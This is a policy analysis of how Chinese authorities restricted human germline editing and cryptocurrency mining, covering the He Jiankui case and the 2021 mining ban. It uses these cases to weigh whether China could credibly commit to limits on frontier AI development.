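# How China has restricted emerging technologies at home, and whether it could commit to limits on frontier AI

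## Who restricts technology in China, and what makes a commitment credible

Chinese authorities have restricted several emerging technologies inside the country, including human germline editing (changing DNA in eggs, sperm or embryos so that children can inherit the change), cryptocurrency mining (running computers to validate transactions on networks such as Bitcoin in return for new coins) and deep synthesis (the Chinese legal term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes). The restriction on mining worked fastest. China had the world's largest Bitcoin mining industry when the government banned mining in 2021. Rauchs's *Geographic shift* (2021) found that declared mining on the mainland had dropped to effectively zero by the end of that August. But Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reported that covert operations had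 made the country a major hub again by the following January.

A government that can shut down an industry in months might also be able to hold back frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. The question became practical in September 2026, when leaders of US AI laboratories proposed pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier development. Anyone who slows down wants to know whether rivals will do the same. Even if Chinese authorities could enforce a limit at home, foreign governments would still need a reason to believe they would keep enforcing it. Both enforcement and credibility depend on who gives orders in China and what form the orders take.

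### Who gives the orders

The Chinese Communist Party stands above the state. A small group of Party leaders, headed by General Secretary Xi Jinping, sets policy, and state bodies turn it into rules. The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023, China Daily's English text) places all lawmaking under the Party's leadership, and the *Regulations on Procedures for the Formulation of Rules* (2017, Lexis China) require ministries to follow the Party's policies and decisions when they write rules.

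The State Council, headed by the premier, is the central government. Under the constitution, it can enact regulations and issue decisions and orders (Library of Congress, *A Guide to Chinese Legal Research*, 2020). It oversees the ministries and commissions. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the state planning body. It was a natural choice to lead the mining ban because it controls energy policy and large investments. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content and public AI services, and it also serves as the office of a Party commission. Provincial governments carry out central orders and write local rules. They also employ many of the inspectors and need to raise revenue, so their interests can differ from the central government's.

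The Party's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection investigates Party members for corruption and disobedience and can end their careers. A provincial official who ignores a central order may therefore risk more than a reprimand from a ministry.

This chart does not describe how every rule comes about. Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) traces the country's first binding AI rules to mid-level officials, academics, journalists and technology companies' policy staff. Xi set the general direction and backed the final decision, but he does not appear to have helped draft the rules. A 2020 magazine article about delivery riders endangered by scheduling algorithms led, within a year, to provisions protecting such workers. Companies persuaded regulators to use the term "deep synthesis" instead of "deepfakes". In *State, Society, and Market*, Chen and Xu argue more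 broadly, from the examples of limits on children's screen use and the regulation of content, that firms and social groups help produce the norms that outsiders attribute to the state alone.

Both accounts are persuasive about consumer services but are a weaker guide to a limit on frontier AI, which would conflict with the State Council's 2017 goal for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. The top leadership could hardly leave a decision that important to mid-level officials.

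### From criminal law to unwritten instructions

Chinese authorities can restrict a technology through at least six kinds of instrument. The Legislation Law, which *NPC 2023* (NPC Observer, 2023) says has "semi-constitutional status", sets the rank of the top three but does not cover the others.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Legal force | What reversal takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress (the legislature) or its Standing Committee | Overrides everything except the constitution | Another vote of the legislature |
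| State Council regulation | State Council, over the premier's signature | Overrides ministry and provincial rules | A new State Council order |
| Ministry rule | One ministry, or several jointly | Binding, within limits that higher law sets | A decision by the ministry's leaders or the State Council |
| Notice | Almost any government body | Generally binding, but below all of the above | Another notice |
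| Ethical guideline | Ministries or expert committees | Advisory, unless a binding rule adopts it | A revised text |
| Unwritten instruction | A regulator, to chosen firms | No formal rank | Another instruction |

A rule's rank limits the punishments it can impose. Under the Legislation Law, only a law can define a crime or authorize taking away a person's liberty. The legislature may delegate some of its powers to the State Council, normally for no more than five years, but not these. A prison sentence for training a forbidden AI model would therefore need an act of the legislature. Ministries are more restricted and may not add to the obligations of citizens or companies without a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order.

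Rank also affects how long a restriction is likely to last, though less than the table might suggest. A bill before the Standing Committee normally goes through three sessions and at least 30 days of public comment, and repeal follows the same process. But one session is enough in an emergency, or for a narrow amendment on which members broadly agree. The legislature can also suspend parts of a law for a set period without repealing it, and the State Council can do the same with its own regulations. The normal steps make a change slower and more public, but because the Party leads the whole process, they give no independent body the power to stop it.

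Agencies at all levels do much of the everyday regulating through "red-headed" documents, named after their official letterhead, which Horsley describes in *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents*. Conservative estimates put their number in the millions. They bind the public in general, but agencies do not have to follow the Legislation Law's procedures when issuing them. In 2018 the State Council told agencies to check that such documents were legal before issuing them, and not to use them to create new duties or penalties without legal authority. Courts can now review a document, but only when someone challenges an official action based on it. The mining ban was issued through notices, so imposing it did not require a vote by the legislature, and neither would lifting it.

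The measures at the bottom of the table have the lowest legal rank but can have large practical effects. In August 2025 Chinese authorities sent companies guidance against using Nvidia's H20, an AI chip that the US government had just allowed back into the Chinese market, according to Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The CAC went further the following month, telling firms including Alibaba to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and to cancel their orders, some of which would have run to tens of thousands of units. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) relied on unnamed sources because the decision was not public. In January 2026 Reuters relayed a similar report about a third chip, the H200, in *China Asks Tech Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia H200 AI Chips* (2026).

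These instructions show how quickly a regulator can reach the handful of companies that matter in AI. But a foreign government could hardly rely on such an order, because it would learn of the order through a leak, if at all, and might learn of its withdrawal the same way.

### Research, development, production and use

A restriction can also apply to research, development, production or use, and the word "ban" often leaves unclear which is meant. Research is the search for new knowledge, such as a better method of training AI models. Development turns knowledge into a working technology, as when a company trains a particular model. Production means making the technology, or the equipment it needs, in quantity. Use covers running it, selling access to it or applying it to people. A state can forbid one of these while subsidising another. The mining ban, for example, applied to use, specifically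 running machines on the network.

China's early AI rules also regulated how the technology was used. Sheehan points out that the CAC wrote them for online services open to the public, and that the rules on recommendation algorithms never contain the term "artificial intelligence". A company that offers a video generator must label its output and exclude forbidden content. These duties affect what the public sees but don't limit how capable a model may be.

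A limit on frontier AI would have to cover development above all. If it covered only public release, a company could still train a far stronger model and run it internally. Internal use would matter too, because a laboratory can use a strong model to help build the next one. The limit would also weaken over time if it ignored research, because better training methods let a developer reach a given capability with less compute (the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run AI models). But restricting research would mean restricting ideas, which are much harder to police than data centres.

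Production matters mostly as a point of control, meaning an input, permit or intermediary through which the state can stop an activity. The Nvidia instructions used one such point, the purchase of chips, but Reuters describes their purpose as balancing AI capability against support for domestic chipmakers. The episode is therefore evidence that the authorities can steer compute, but not that they want less of it.

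### Four tests of a commitment

A commitment is credible if others have reason to believe it. There are four tests: whether those making the commitment can keep it, whether they gain by keeping it now, whether they will still gain by keeping it later, and whether others would see if they broke it.

Capacity to enforce is the authorities' ability to find the activity and stop it. This usually depends on a point of control and on officials who will use it. Willingness means that the leadership prefers having the limit to not having it, given what rivals are doing. A state may have ample capacity but no wish to use it, in which case outsiders can learn little from even a good record of past bans.

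Durability is whether a restriction lasts after it is announced. A restriction that suited everyone in its first year can become hard to maintain when leaders change, prices rise, or a rival pulls ahead. Observability is whether outsiders could detect a breach early enough to respond. It differs from capacity because it depends on what outsiders know. A ministry may know exactly what each domestic laboratory is training while foreign governments know almost nothing.

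A restriction that serves only domestic ends does not need to pass the last test. China's mine closures could serve Beijing's purposes without proof to anyone abroad that the mines had closed. A mutual limit on frontier AI needs to pass all four tests, because each side would be relying on the other's conduct when it gave something up.

### Why a government that acts fast may struggle to bind itself

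Political scientists have studied whether governments keep their commitments mainly by looking at property rights. A ruler who wants people to invest promises not to seize the proceeds. But once a factory is built, the ruler is tempted to seize it, and investors who foresee this don't build it. Courts and elections can restrain a government from breaking its promises. Where they are weak, nobody can stop the ruler, which allows the ruler to act quickly but also makes the ruler's promises doubtful.

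Gehlbach and Keefer (2007), in *Investment Without Democracy*, modelled how a ruler could credibly promise not to seize investors' property without democracy. The ruler makes a share *s* of investors party insiders. Insiders notice when other insiders lose property, whereas outsiders see only their own losses. Protest is safe only if more than *k* people join in, so a ruler who robs *k* insiders or fewer meets no resistance and keeps everything. Robbing more of them sets off a protest, after which the ruler keeps only a fraction *mq* of the takings, because the victims recover some (leaving the share *q*) and the conflict destroys some (leaving the share *m*). If only insiders have invested, robbing all of them yields *s* × *mq*, compared with *k* for quiet theft, in units of what the ruler takes from each person. Robbing them all therefore gains the ruler no more than quiet theft as long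 as *s* is no greater than *k*/(*mq*). But *s* must also be larger than *k*, because otherwise the insiders could not protest safely.

Gehlbach and Keefer's main historical example was China. They argued that changes inside the Party after Mao let its leaders make promises that members could trust, and that those members drove much of the investment behind the country's growth. Magaloni similarly concludes in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* that deals between rulers and their allies hold when a party controls access to office and everyone expects the party to last. A dictator has a reason to give the party that control, because allies with secure prospects are less likely to plot a coup.

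It is doubtful that this fits China well today. *Balances, Norms and Institutions* (2021) argues that elite politics in the Party never became institutionalised, and points to members' duty to uphold Xi personally as the Party's core. The legislature removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018. Promises seem to be worth less where one person dominates. A study by Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, which the Harris School of Public Policy summarised in *Personalist Penalty* (2025), compared 179 countries between 1960 and 2010. Autocracies with working parties, legislatures or military constraints grew about as fast as democracies, while those under a single dominant leader grew markedly more slowly, partly because of low private investment. Chyzh's study of international agreements found that party regimes under a personal boss seem to be the only type of authoritarian government that lacks the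 constraints that produce compliance. These regimes were also more likely than democracies to sign agreements, so their signatures are weak evidence that they intend to comply.

Growth rates are an indirect measure of whether a state would honour a limit on AI, and the data stop before Xi took power. The property model is also hard to apply to AI. In that model, leaders keep a promise because the people who would lose from a breach are inside the Party and can retaliate. If Chinese leaders quietly allowed a forbidden training run, the losers would be foreign governments and whoever bears the risk from the AI model. It is hard to name a powerful group within the Party that would suffer enough to resist.

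The argument that autocracies can nevertheless commit starts with what political scientists call an audience cost. A leader who makes a public threat or promise and then retreats looks weak or incompetent to the people who keep that leader in office. In an autocracy, senior officials can impose this cost if they can confer without fear of the leader's police and would keep their posts under a successor. Ordinary citizens may impose some of it too. *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime* (2020) reports survey experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, in which empty threats and commitments exposed the government to public disapproval.

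Disapproval in a survey falls short of threatening anyone's position. People must also hear about a retreat before they can disapprove of it. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* finds that a free press and rules for removing the executive help determine the size of audience costs in any type of regime. China has no free press. A public withdrawal from an AI agreement might embarrass its leaders at home, but secret cheating would not, unless foreigners exposed it and Chinese citizens or officials believed them.

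Reputation abroad can make a commitment credible without a domestic audience. A government that expects to negotiate over trade, arms and climate for decades will be trusted less in all those talks if it breaks its word in one. This restrains a leader who values future deals and thinks a breach would be discovered, but it has much less effect on one who believes a lead in AI would decide the later negotiations anyway. The remaining device is delegation, which gives the decision to a body the leader cannot easily overrule. China has no such regulator, because the CAC and the ministries all answer to the leadership that would be making the promise.

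Hyde and Saunders argue in *Recapturing Regime Type in International Relations* (2020) that every government starts with some level of domestic constraint, usually higher in democracies, which leaders can then choose to raise or lower. Autocrats can constrain themselves, though not, they write, "with equal ease, frequency, or risk". A Chinese leader who wanted foreign governments to believe in a limit on frontier AI would have to accept constraints that an unpublished instruction avoids, by announcing the limit in person, having the legislature write it into law, and letting outsiders see enough to notice if it lapsed.

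## Human germline editing: criminal law and control of clinics

Germline editing is the only one of the three technologies with its own criminal offence in China. The legislature created it in December 2020, two years after a Chinese scientist announced the birth of twins whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. Ministry rules had forbidden such experiments since 2003.

### Fifteen years of ministry rules

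The 2003 rules were a response to a conference abstract that year, which reported a pregnancy in China from pronuclear transfer, an infertility treatment that moves the nuclear DNA of a fertilised egg into a donor's egg. None of the three fetuses came to term. According to *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*, the Ministry of Health swiftly issued clinical guidelines forbidding both the technique and gene editing for infertility. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* describes the prohibition more widely, as covering any manipulation of the genome in human eggs, sperm or embryos for reproduction.

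Also in 2003, the Ministry of Health and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued separate ethical guidelines for laboratory research on embryonic stem cells. These limited embryo research to the first 14 days of development, forbade research on human cloning and required institutions to set up ethics committees.

In principle, clinics gave the authorities a good way to control germline editing. An edited embryo must be implanted to become a child, and every Chinese clinic that offers assisted reproduction needs certification from the health ministry, now called the National Health Commission (NHC). But the penalties were weak. Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, found that punishment for breaking ministry rules often went no further than a warning or a notice of criticism. A ministry rule could not impose prison.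 Enforcement was also lax, according to Wang, Shang and Zhang (2022), in *Human Genome Editing After the "CRISPR Babies"*.

The ethics committee at a researcher's own hospital or institute was responsible for stopping bad experiments. Peng, Lv and colleagues (2022) point out in *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China* that researchers needed no approval from any higher body, that no law gave the committees authority, and that standards could vary between committees. Zou and colleagues report that members often held other posts in the same institution and had no relevant training. Even a good committee could judge only the proposals it received, so a researcher who hid an experiment or forged the committee's approval might face no other check.

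### The He Jiankui case

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, did both. *Making sense of it all* recounts that provincial and city investigators later found he had secretly begun to assemble a team, including foreigners, in June 2016. Between March 2017 and November 2018 he used forged ethics papers to recruit eight couples. The men had HIV, and the assisted-reproduction rules exclude people with HIV, so his team had healthy people take the men's blood tests. He paid each couple 280,000 yuan (about $40,000) to keep the trial confidential, according to the bioethicists Ruipeng Lei and Renzong Qiu in the Hastings Center's *Chinese Bioethicists*.

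The team used CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise gene-editing tool, to alter the CCR5 gene in the embryos, hoping to make the children resistant to HIV. Practitioners working for He implanted the embryos, and two women gave birth to three children. Many scientists thought the experiment was reckless and also unnecessary, because antiviral drugs already offered a safer and better-tested way to control HIV infection.

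MIT Technology Review reported on 25 November 2018 that Chinese scientists were creating gene-edited babies. He Jiankui announced the birth of twins the next day, just before an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong. The authorities began to investigate only after the news broke, nearly two and a half years after he started assembling his team. More than 300 Chinese scientists signed an open letter denouncing the experiment, as Cook reports in *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*. The authorities suspended He's research on 29 November, and his university dismissed him on 21 January 2019, the day Xinhua, the state news agency, published the investigators' findings.

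On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen district court convicted He and two colleagues of illegal medical practice. It sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). All three pleaded guilty, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). The two colleagues were embryologists. Zhang Renli received two years in prison and a fine of 1 million yuan, and Qin Jinzhou received a suspended sentence of 18 months and a fine of 500,000 yuan, according to BioNews, a news service on genetics and fertility. The NHC also banned all three for life from working in assisted reproduction, and the Ministry of Science and Technology barred them from public research funds.

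### Did the court stretch the law?

The court convicted He under Article 336 of the Criminal Law, which punishes people who practise medicine without a licence when the circumstances are serious. Lei and Qiu noted that the court also blamed the defendants for breaking regulations and crossing ethical lines, though neither was a crime in China. They found it "ridiculous" that a scandal over heritable editing had been reduced to a case of unlicensed practice. Shao Bowen argued in the magazine Sixth Tone, according to Cook's summary, that the prosecution stretched the law, because only the 2003 ministry rules had forbidden the experiment. Shao saw the decision to prosecute more as a signal of zero tolerance than as a legal decision.

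The wording of the article does fit the facts. Lei and Qiu accept that a clinical trial can count as medical activity, and none of the defendants had a medical licence. But it is odd for guilt to depend on a licence. In the Hastings Center's *From Gene-Edited Embryos to Covid*, Yuting Zhu and Jonathan Moreno ask what would have happened if the team had been doctors. Prosecutors would then have had to prove malpractice, which requires a patient's death or grave harm, and any harm from edited genes may not appear for many years. On that reading, qualified doctors might have gone unpunished for the same experiment.

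The sentence was also fairly light. Similar conduct could bring up to 10 years in prison in Britain and 20 in France, according to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*. The case shows that Chinese authorities can punish a conspicuous offender even when few laws cover the conduct, but it gave other researchers and foreign governments much less idea of how the next offender would be treated.

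### What each later rule forbids

The legislature passed clearer rules within about two years. Article 1009 of the Civil Code, adopted in May 2020, requires research and medical work on human genes and embryos to follow existing laws and state rules, and forbids it to endanger health, offend morality or harm the public interest. The article sets no fine or prison term, though Peng and colleagues expect violators to face civil claims for infringing personal rights. Bioethics Today's *What does the future hold for gene editing in China?* criticised a late draft of the Code for referring researchers back to rules that had already proved inadequate.

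The Biosecurity Law of October 2020 added heavier administrative penalties. People who carry out prohibited biotechnology research, development or applications face fines of 1 million to 10 million yuan, or 10 to 20 times their illegal income. Those directly responsible can lose their professional certificates and the right to work in the field, for ten years or for life.

The new criminal offence took effect on 1 March 2021. It prohibits implanting an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, or an edited or cloned animal embryo in a person. In serious circumstances the penalty is a fine, short-term detention or up to three years in prison. In especially serious ones it is three to seven years in prison and a fine. Wang and colleagues read the offence as applying to both doctors and non-doctors, which would close the gap in He Jiankui's case. But the law lets judges decide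 what "serious" means, so someone who repeated his experiment might still receive no more than the three years he did.

The scandal also led the authorities to build a national system for reviewing the ethics of science. In July 2019 they approved a plan for a national ethics commission. Peng and colleagues date its creation to October 2019, but Zou and colleagues date it to October 2021. The central offices of the Party and the State Council issued general principles in March 2022, and two sets of binding review measures followed in 2023. In February 2023 the NHC and three other bodies extended ethics review from biomedical research to the life sciences more widely.

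In September ten bodies issued the second set, the Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023) (trial measures for ethics review of science and technology). It covers research and development in universities, hospitals and companies, and has applied since 1 December 2023. An institution that works in an ethically sensitive area must have a review committee of at least seven people, including some from outside the institution. Seven kinds of work also need a second review by experts, including basic research that changes the nuclear DNA of human germ cells, fertilised eggs or unimplanted embryos, and work on some AI systems. The institution must send these projects to a provincial or national authority, which appoints at least five experts, none of them from the committee that first approved the project. Two-thirds of the experts must agree. The institution then registers the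 project on a national platform within 30 days and normally reviews it at least every six months.

This fixes much of what Peng and colleagues had criticised about purely local review, but it does less about deception. The measures list forged approvals and unreviewed experiments as violations but leave the punishment to other laws. They also make an institution the first to investigate its own staff.

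In July 2024 the national commission's medical ethics subcommittee published *人类基因组编辑研究伦理指引* (ethical guidelines for human genome editing research). The guidelines describe any clinical research on germline editing as irresponsible for now and do not allow it. Researchers may consider it only once they have resolved safety and effectiveness problems and weighed the alternatives, and once society broadly agrees, and even then only with rigorous assessment and strict supervision. The guidelines carry no penalties of their own.

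The most recent rule applies directly to hospitals and carries penalties. Premier Li Qiang signed the State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), known as Order 818, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 May 2026. It covers clinical research and the later use of new techniques on patients. Its definition of clinical research expressly includes altering human germ cells or embryos and then implanting them. It bans clinical research on any technique that laws or state rules prohibit or that raises major ethical problems, and germline editing seems to meet both descriptions.

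An institution that does so must pay 1 million to 10 million yuan, or 10 to 20 times its illegal gains if those reach 1 million yuan. It also loses the right to do such research for five years and may lose its licence. The people responsible face fines of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan and a ban of ten years to life. The fine for using an unapproved technique on patients is smaller, at 500,000 to 5 million yuan, or five to ten times the gains if they are large.

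Order 818 also restricts who may do permitted research. Only hospitals in the top official grade qualify, and a licensed senior doctor must lead each study. The hospital's academic and ethics committees must both approve the study, and the hospital must register it with the NHC within five working days. Registering a study does not mean the NHC has approved it, but the NHC can suspend a study it finds risky and must stop one that poses major risks. Inspectors may enter premises, copy records and seal equipment, and the state rewards people who report violations. Military hospitals answer not to the NHC but to bodies under the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

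### What remains lawful

Chinese scientists may still edit human embryos in the laboratory. They must obtain the embryos legally, explain why no alternative would work, and pass the outside review. They may not use the embryos to start a pregnancy, and the 14-day limit also applies.

This distinction between laboratory and clinic predates the scandal. In 2015 a team under Huang Junjiu at Sun Yat-sen University used CRISPR on embryos that could not have developed into children, to target the gene responsible for the blood disorder β-thalassaemia. Many Western scientists objected. Qiu, one of the bioethicists who later criticised He's conviction, defended the experiment as basic research but argued that editing for reproduction should stay forbidden. Chinese law is now close to his position, which is fairly permissive. A 2020 survey of 96 countries, which Zou and colleagues cite, found that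 only 11, including China, allowed laboratory research of this kind.

Clinical research may also involve editing body cells, which does not affect a patient's descendants. By 2023 hospitals and companies had registered more than 20 CRISPR trials in mainland China. The authorities have taken the same approach to embryo models, which scientists grow from stem cells. As *What counts as an embryo?* explains, guidelines of April 2025 permit research on these models under ethical conditions but forbid implanting them in a uterus.

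The crime is therefore implantation, the last step. The offence does not apply to embryos kept outside the body. Wang and colleagues give the example of Chinese scientists who grew embryos containing both human and monkey cells this way for 19 days.

### Evidence of compliance

He Jiankui's prosecution remains the best known for germline editing in China, and it took place before the specific offence existed. According to Li (2026), in *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology*, later cases would be difficult to bring because the experiments are so specialised that investigators have trouble collecting evidence, and because several departments share supervision, which can leave gaps between them. Scientific American's *What CRISPR-Baby Prison Sentences Mean for Research* reported that Chinese scientists predicted after the verdict that the sentences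 would deter others. They may have been right, but few or no prosecutions would be just as likely if violations were going unnoticed.

There is more evidence of evasion where patients are willing to pay. In April 2026 the NHC published draft rules to implement Order 818. They were meant to close loopholes that had let some institutions profit from experimental treatments, as Caixin reported in *China Moves to Tighten Oversight of Cutting-Edge Biomedical Therapies* (2026). Order 818 forbids charging study participants. Offenders must refund the money and can be fined up to five times the amount. A clinic selling an unproven cell therapy does not break the germline ban. But the same health authorities supervise both embryo editing and such therapies, and they were still closing these loopholes more than seven years after He's announcement. Order 818 has been in force for only seven months,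 which is too short a time to judge its effect.

He Jiankui returned to science soon after his release in April 2022. Hong Kong granted him a work visa in February 2023, then revoked it and opened a criminal investigation into false statements in his application, according to the online biography *He Jiankui*. That September, Wuchang University of Technology in Wuhan recruited him. The sanctions on him cover assisted reproduction, research funds and permits for work on human genetic resources, but would not stop a private backer from paying for his experiments on animals. In 2026 he still could not lawfully lead a clinical study, because Order 818 reserves that role for licensed doctors.

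### How much the ban proves

The Chinese government gave up little by imposing the ban. There was no germline-editing industry to close, so no province stood to lose revenue. The government did have a commercial and strategic interest in gene editing more broadly, which Li describes as a priority in national plans for the bioeconomy, but it left that work lawful. A limit on frontier AI could not exempt the valuable work in the same way, because it would have to restrict the development of stronger models.

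China also did not give up an advantage to a rival. A survey that Wang and colleagues cite found that 75 of 106 countries prohibited the use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions. The rest had no clear prohibition or no available information, but no country openly permitted it. Chinese leaders also had a reputation to repair. Some critics had called He's work "ethical dumping", meaning the transfer of unethical experiments to countries with looser rules. A government in this position would probably want the ban whether or not anyone else could check compliance. China's willingness to keep the ban is therefore weak evidence that it would keep a limit that required large sacrifices and that a competitor might break.

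The case also suggests that secret experiments would be hard to detect. He Jiankui wanted fame and announced the births himself. A scientist who wanted only the result could have stayed silent, and the children would have looked like any others. The experiment took a small team, a common laboratory tool and a few cooperative practitioners. Peng and colleagues warn that researchers can still work covertly and bypass review without regulators knowing. If the NHC cannot be sure that nobody is repeating the experiment, a foreign government has even less chance of knowing.

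Officials have begun to prepare in case the ban is not permanent. BioNews' *China's ethics guidelines* reports that Xiaomei Zhai, a leading author of the 2024 guidelines, said one aim was to "leave an opening" for future clinical research on germline editing. Zou and colleagues also see a shift towards supporting innovation. International scientific opinion has moved in a similar direction. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research reclassified heritable editing from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted". The subcommittee could revise its guidelines without a legislative vote. The criminal offence is a bigger obstacle because it has no exception for approved trials. Before a Chinese hospital could begin one without legal risk, the legislature would have to amend the offence, or the courts would have to accept that an authorised implantation is not "serious".

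## Cryptocurrency mining: cutting off electricity

Before Chinese authorities banned mining in 2021, some local governments had attracted it with tax breaks and cheap electricity. The ban was therefore a harder test of enforcement than the one on germline editing. Officials had to close profitable mines, and miners had a strong reason to continue in secret.

Bitcoin miners compete for each payment of new coins by racing to solve a puzzle that can only be solved by trial and error. Miners who make more guesses per second are more likely to win, so they run many specialised machines, called rigs, day and night. The combined speed of all these machines is called the hashrate, and researchers use it to estimate each country's share of mining.

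### Why miners gathered in four provinces

Mining rigs use so much electricity that miners go where it is cheapest. *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) found that nearly 90% of Chinese Bitcoin mining took place in Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia, Sichuan and Yunnan. Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia rely heavily on coal, while Sichuan and Yunnan have large hydropower dams. All four produced more electricity than they needed and sent, on average, about 35% of their output to other provinces.

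Miners moved between regions with the seasons. Sichuan and Yunnan hosted 63% of the national hashrate in the wet summer months, when hydropower was plentiful, but only 30% in the dry winter months.

This concentration made the industry easy to find and let the central government reach nine-tenths of it through four provincial governments. A large mine draws a heavy, constant load that a power company can see on its meters, and it stops running if the power is cut. Many mines had also registered as data centres to obtain local subsidies, so officials often had their addresses.

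### From a signal in May to a notice in September

In 2017 Chinese authorities restricted cryptocurrency trading and banned the sale of new coins to raise money, but they left mining alone. The first move against mining came from a province, Inner Mongolia, which published draft rules in February 2021 that would have banned new mines and let existing ones continue.

On 21 May 2021 a State Council committee responsible for financial stability promised to crack down on Bitcoin mining and trading. The statement contained no detailed rules, but the provinces acted on it within weeks. Inner Mongolia published eight measures against mining on 25 May. Officials in Xinjiang ordered mines at industrial plants to close on 9 June, and three days later Yunnan's energy bureau said it would cut off miners' power. Sichuan, which had surplus hydropower, waited until 18 June. It then told electricity companies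 to stop supplying mines at once and barred local authorities from approving new ones. Officials there had already identified 26 suspected projects, according to China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021).

The national rule came after most of the closures. The NDRC and ten other bodies signed a notice on 3 September and published it on 24 September. The notice banned new mines immediately and required existing ones to close on a timetable. It made provincial governments responsible for the result and assigned the work to cities and counties. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) reported that progress against new mines would count when local governments were assessed on energy saving.

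The ban covered only the use of mining rigs, which was what consumed the electricity. Companies could still design, make and sell rigs, and China was the main producer. George and colleagues cite an estimate that Bitmain, a company founded in Beijing, made 70% of the world's Bitcoin rigs in 2018.

The notice gave energy use and carbon emissions as its reasons, and described mining as contributing little to the economy or to technical progress. The May statement had also mentioned financial risk. Some provinces had a further reason to comply, because they had energy targets to meet. In June 2021 the NDRC gave nine of them, including Xinjiang and Yunnan, its most serious warning for falling behind.

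### Prices, pledges and courts

Power companies could disconnect a mine. For mines that were winding down, the notice added 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour to the price of electricity and let provinces add more. Sichuan added 2 yuan and Inner Mongolia added 1 yuan, while businesses there normally paid about 0.6 to 0.8 yuan. A miner in Sichuan would have paid around four times the usual price, enough on its own to make most mining unprofitable.

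In November 2021 the NDRC turned to industrial-scale mining and to state-owned organisations that were mining. Its spokeswoman, Meng Wei, said offenders could face punitive electricity charges, according to Forkast, a cryptocurrency news service. State-owned organisations were awkward to target because some had their own premises and power contracts, and their managers belonged to the same political system as the inspectors.

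The authorities also looked for mining on computer networks. The People's Bank of China's *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading* (2021) committed the central bank and the CAC to improving the technology for tracking it. The authorities could apparently find even small operations. That November, Peking University (2021) told its departments that higher authorities had reported mining on some of its computers. Most of these computers had a virus that mined for someone else.

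In June 2022 Shanghai's economic and planning authorities told data-centre operators to check their own premises and sign a pledge not to mine. The pledge went into the city's public credit records, and operators who broke it faced higher electricity prices and credit penalties. This shifted some of the inspection work to companies that knew what their customers were running.

Mining did not become a crime, so miners who broke no other law faced administrative penalties rather than prison. But they lost the protection of contract law. In a case that the Supreme People's Court published as a model in 2023, a company sued a Beijing data-centre operator for 5.3 million yuan in mining income lost to repeated power failures. The court dismissed the claim, ruling that the contract was void because mining harmed the environment. Anyone who paid for hosting or rigs risked having no remedy if the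 other side cheated.

### The punishment of Xiao Yi

Local officials could still protect a mine. Xiao Yi was Party chief of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province (not the larger Fuzhou in Fujian) from 2017 to 2021. He gave crypto-mining companies subsidies, funding and guaranteed electricity. *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison for scheme involving bribes* (Shen, 2023) reports that mining came to use a tenth of the city's power. One company, Jiumu Group Genesis Technology, posed as a big-data and cloud-computing business. State television reported that Xiao told it to "put up a performance" when other officials came to inspect.

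In November 2021 he became the first official the Party's discipline commission had expelled over alleged corruption linked to mining, as Orange Wang reported in the South China Morning Post. In August 2023 a court in Hangzhou sentenced him to life in prison for taking more than 125 million yuan ($17 million) in bribes between 2008 and 2021. He also received six years for abusing his power, which included his support for mining companies, according to Cao (2023) in *Former adviser jailed for bribery*, which reports the sentence for each charge. The headline of Caixin's *Ex-Provincial Official Gets Life for Bribery and Aiding Crypto Mining* (2023) could wrongly suggest that the life sentence was also for aiding mining.

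Six years is still a heavy penalty, especially since Xiao gave most of this support before the ban existed. Other officials could conclude that backing an industry the leadership later turns against may end their careers. It is less clear whether Xiao would have gone to prison without the bribes. Posing as a cloud-computing company had also helped for years to protect a business that used a tenth of a city's electricity.

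### How much electricity the ban saved

George and colleagues estimated the ban's effect from electricity records, which are useful because a miner can disguise an internet connection more easily than a large power bill. They used difference-in-differences, which compares changes in two groups. For example, electricity use might rise by 2% in provinces without mining and fall by 3% in provinces with it. If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same percentage, the ban's effect is a fall of five percentage points.

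They had monthly records from January 2018 to July 2023. They compared the four mining provinces with the rest of the country and counted every month from May 2021 as after the ban. In simplified form, their equation was:

electricity use = β × (mining province × after the ban) + the province's usual level for that calendar month + changes common to all provinces that month + weather + the province's own trend

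The term in brackets equals one for a mining province after the ban and zero otherwise, so β measures the ban's effect. They estimated that the ban cut electricity use in each mining province by 1,170 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a month, or about 5% of earlier use. Across four provinces, that is about 4,680 GWh a month, which they put at 0.59% of China's total electricity use. This is about as much as Portugal uses in a month, and equals a constant demand of 6.4 gigawatts, or about six large nuclear reactors.

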